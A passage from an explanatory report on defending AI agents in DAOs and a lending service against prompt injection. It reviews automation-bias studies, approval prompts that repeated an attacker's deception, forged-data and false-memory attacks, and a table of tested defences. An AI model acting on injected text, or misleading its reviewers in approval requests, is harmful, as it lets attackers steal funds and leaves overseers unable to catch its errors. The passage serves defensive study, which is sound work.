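The argument from speed is stronger, but only for urgent decisions. Pausing withdrawals is urgent and a person can reverse it, so it is reasonable to let an agent do it, particularly at night. A treasury payment is rarely urgent and often irreversible, so a DAO gains little by automating the final decision, though an agent could still screen the applications.

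### Can a person catch the mistake?

Asking a person to approve important actions helps only if that person can see what the agent got wrong. In Choi and colleagues' attacks, the coding agents repeated the false belief behind the command when they asked for approval. Pasquini and colleagues' agents added true details to a false diagnosis, and those details would have reassured anyone who checked them.

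People also tend to trust automated advice too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave participants a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Those without the aid monitored better. Staff at the lending service may similarly overlook a theft because the agent does not report it, or approve a pause only because the agent recommends one.

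Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Neither experiment involved an attacker, who could choose the cases where reviewers were most likely to follow the advice.

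Frequent approval requests make human review less effective. Miyamura's attack on ChatGPT required the user's approval, but Miyamura warned that ordinary people get tired of deciding and click "confirm" automatically. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also warns in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

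Buterin expects jurors to use language models, so even his jury isn't fully separate from AI. The Deep Funding website shows jurors a summary of each project and a model's recommendation. Jurors praised the summaries, and several felt more confident with them. But Niemerg didn't compare their judgments with those of jurors who saw no recommendation, so it isn't known how much the recommendations swayed them. The summaries also draw partly on the projects' own descriptions, so a project could influence the jury through what it writes about itself. Traders might then be predicting the model's recommendation instead of the jurors' own judgment.

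Giving reviewers more time may not help much either. kronosapiens found that Deep Funding jurors who thought for longer didn't make better decisions. Changing what reviewers see might work better. The lending service could show its staff the balances from the blockchain, the original forum post and its author, and ask for a decision before revealing the agent's recommendation. This would take longer than clicking "approve", so it makes most sense while a short automatic pause is keeping the deposits safe.

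### Official guidance and the evidence behind it

The main government advice on agents is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, released by six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April 2026 and CISA (2026) the next day. The agencies recommend strict limits on privileges, isolation, continuous monitoring and human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. They also advise organisations to start with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

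In December 2025 guidance, the NCSC warned that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, and favoured fixed safeguards outside the model over attempts to keep hostile text away from it. It also suggested that a model that processes email from outsiders should have no access to privileged tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. Taken strictly, this would rule out the lending agent, which reads strangers' posts and can pause withdrawals. The DAO could comply by having the agent only raise an alarm, and letting a fixed program pause withdrawals if the balances are also wrong.

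The Frontier Model Forum describes a rule that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. This would have prevented GitLost, where an agent had all three. The rule helps prevent leaks, but it wouldn't protect the lending agent, which can make a harmful mistake without access to private data.

Earlier sections described tests of several of these recommendations, with mixed results.

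| Recommendation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove tools the agent doesn't need | GitInject | Stopped some attacks, but none on the agent's judgement |
| Keep the model that reads outside text away from the tools | AgentSys | Stopped nearly all attacks, with no loss of ordinary work |
| Enforce fixed rules outside the model | Progent and strict CaMeL, against forged data | Progent let some attacks through; strict CaMeL stopped them all, but the agent did less than half its usual work |
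| Mark outside text as data | Patlan and colleagues' trading agent | Stopped a direct request for money, but not a false memory |
| Ask a person to approve important actions | Choi and colleagues' attacks on real products | Approval prompts often hid or repeated the deception; nobody measured how often people were fooled |

The table omits delays, spending caps, short pauses and gradual deployment because there seem to be no comparable tests of them on agents under attack. This matters little for a cap enforced by a fixed program, because the most an attacker can take is easy to calculate. The value of a delay is harder to predict because it depends on what people do with the extra time. The agencies call for evaluations designed for agents, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks. A DAO could start by replaying past alarms to its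 staff, mixed with some invented thefts, and measuring how long they take to reach the right decision.
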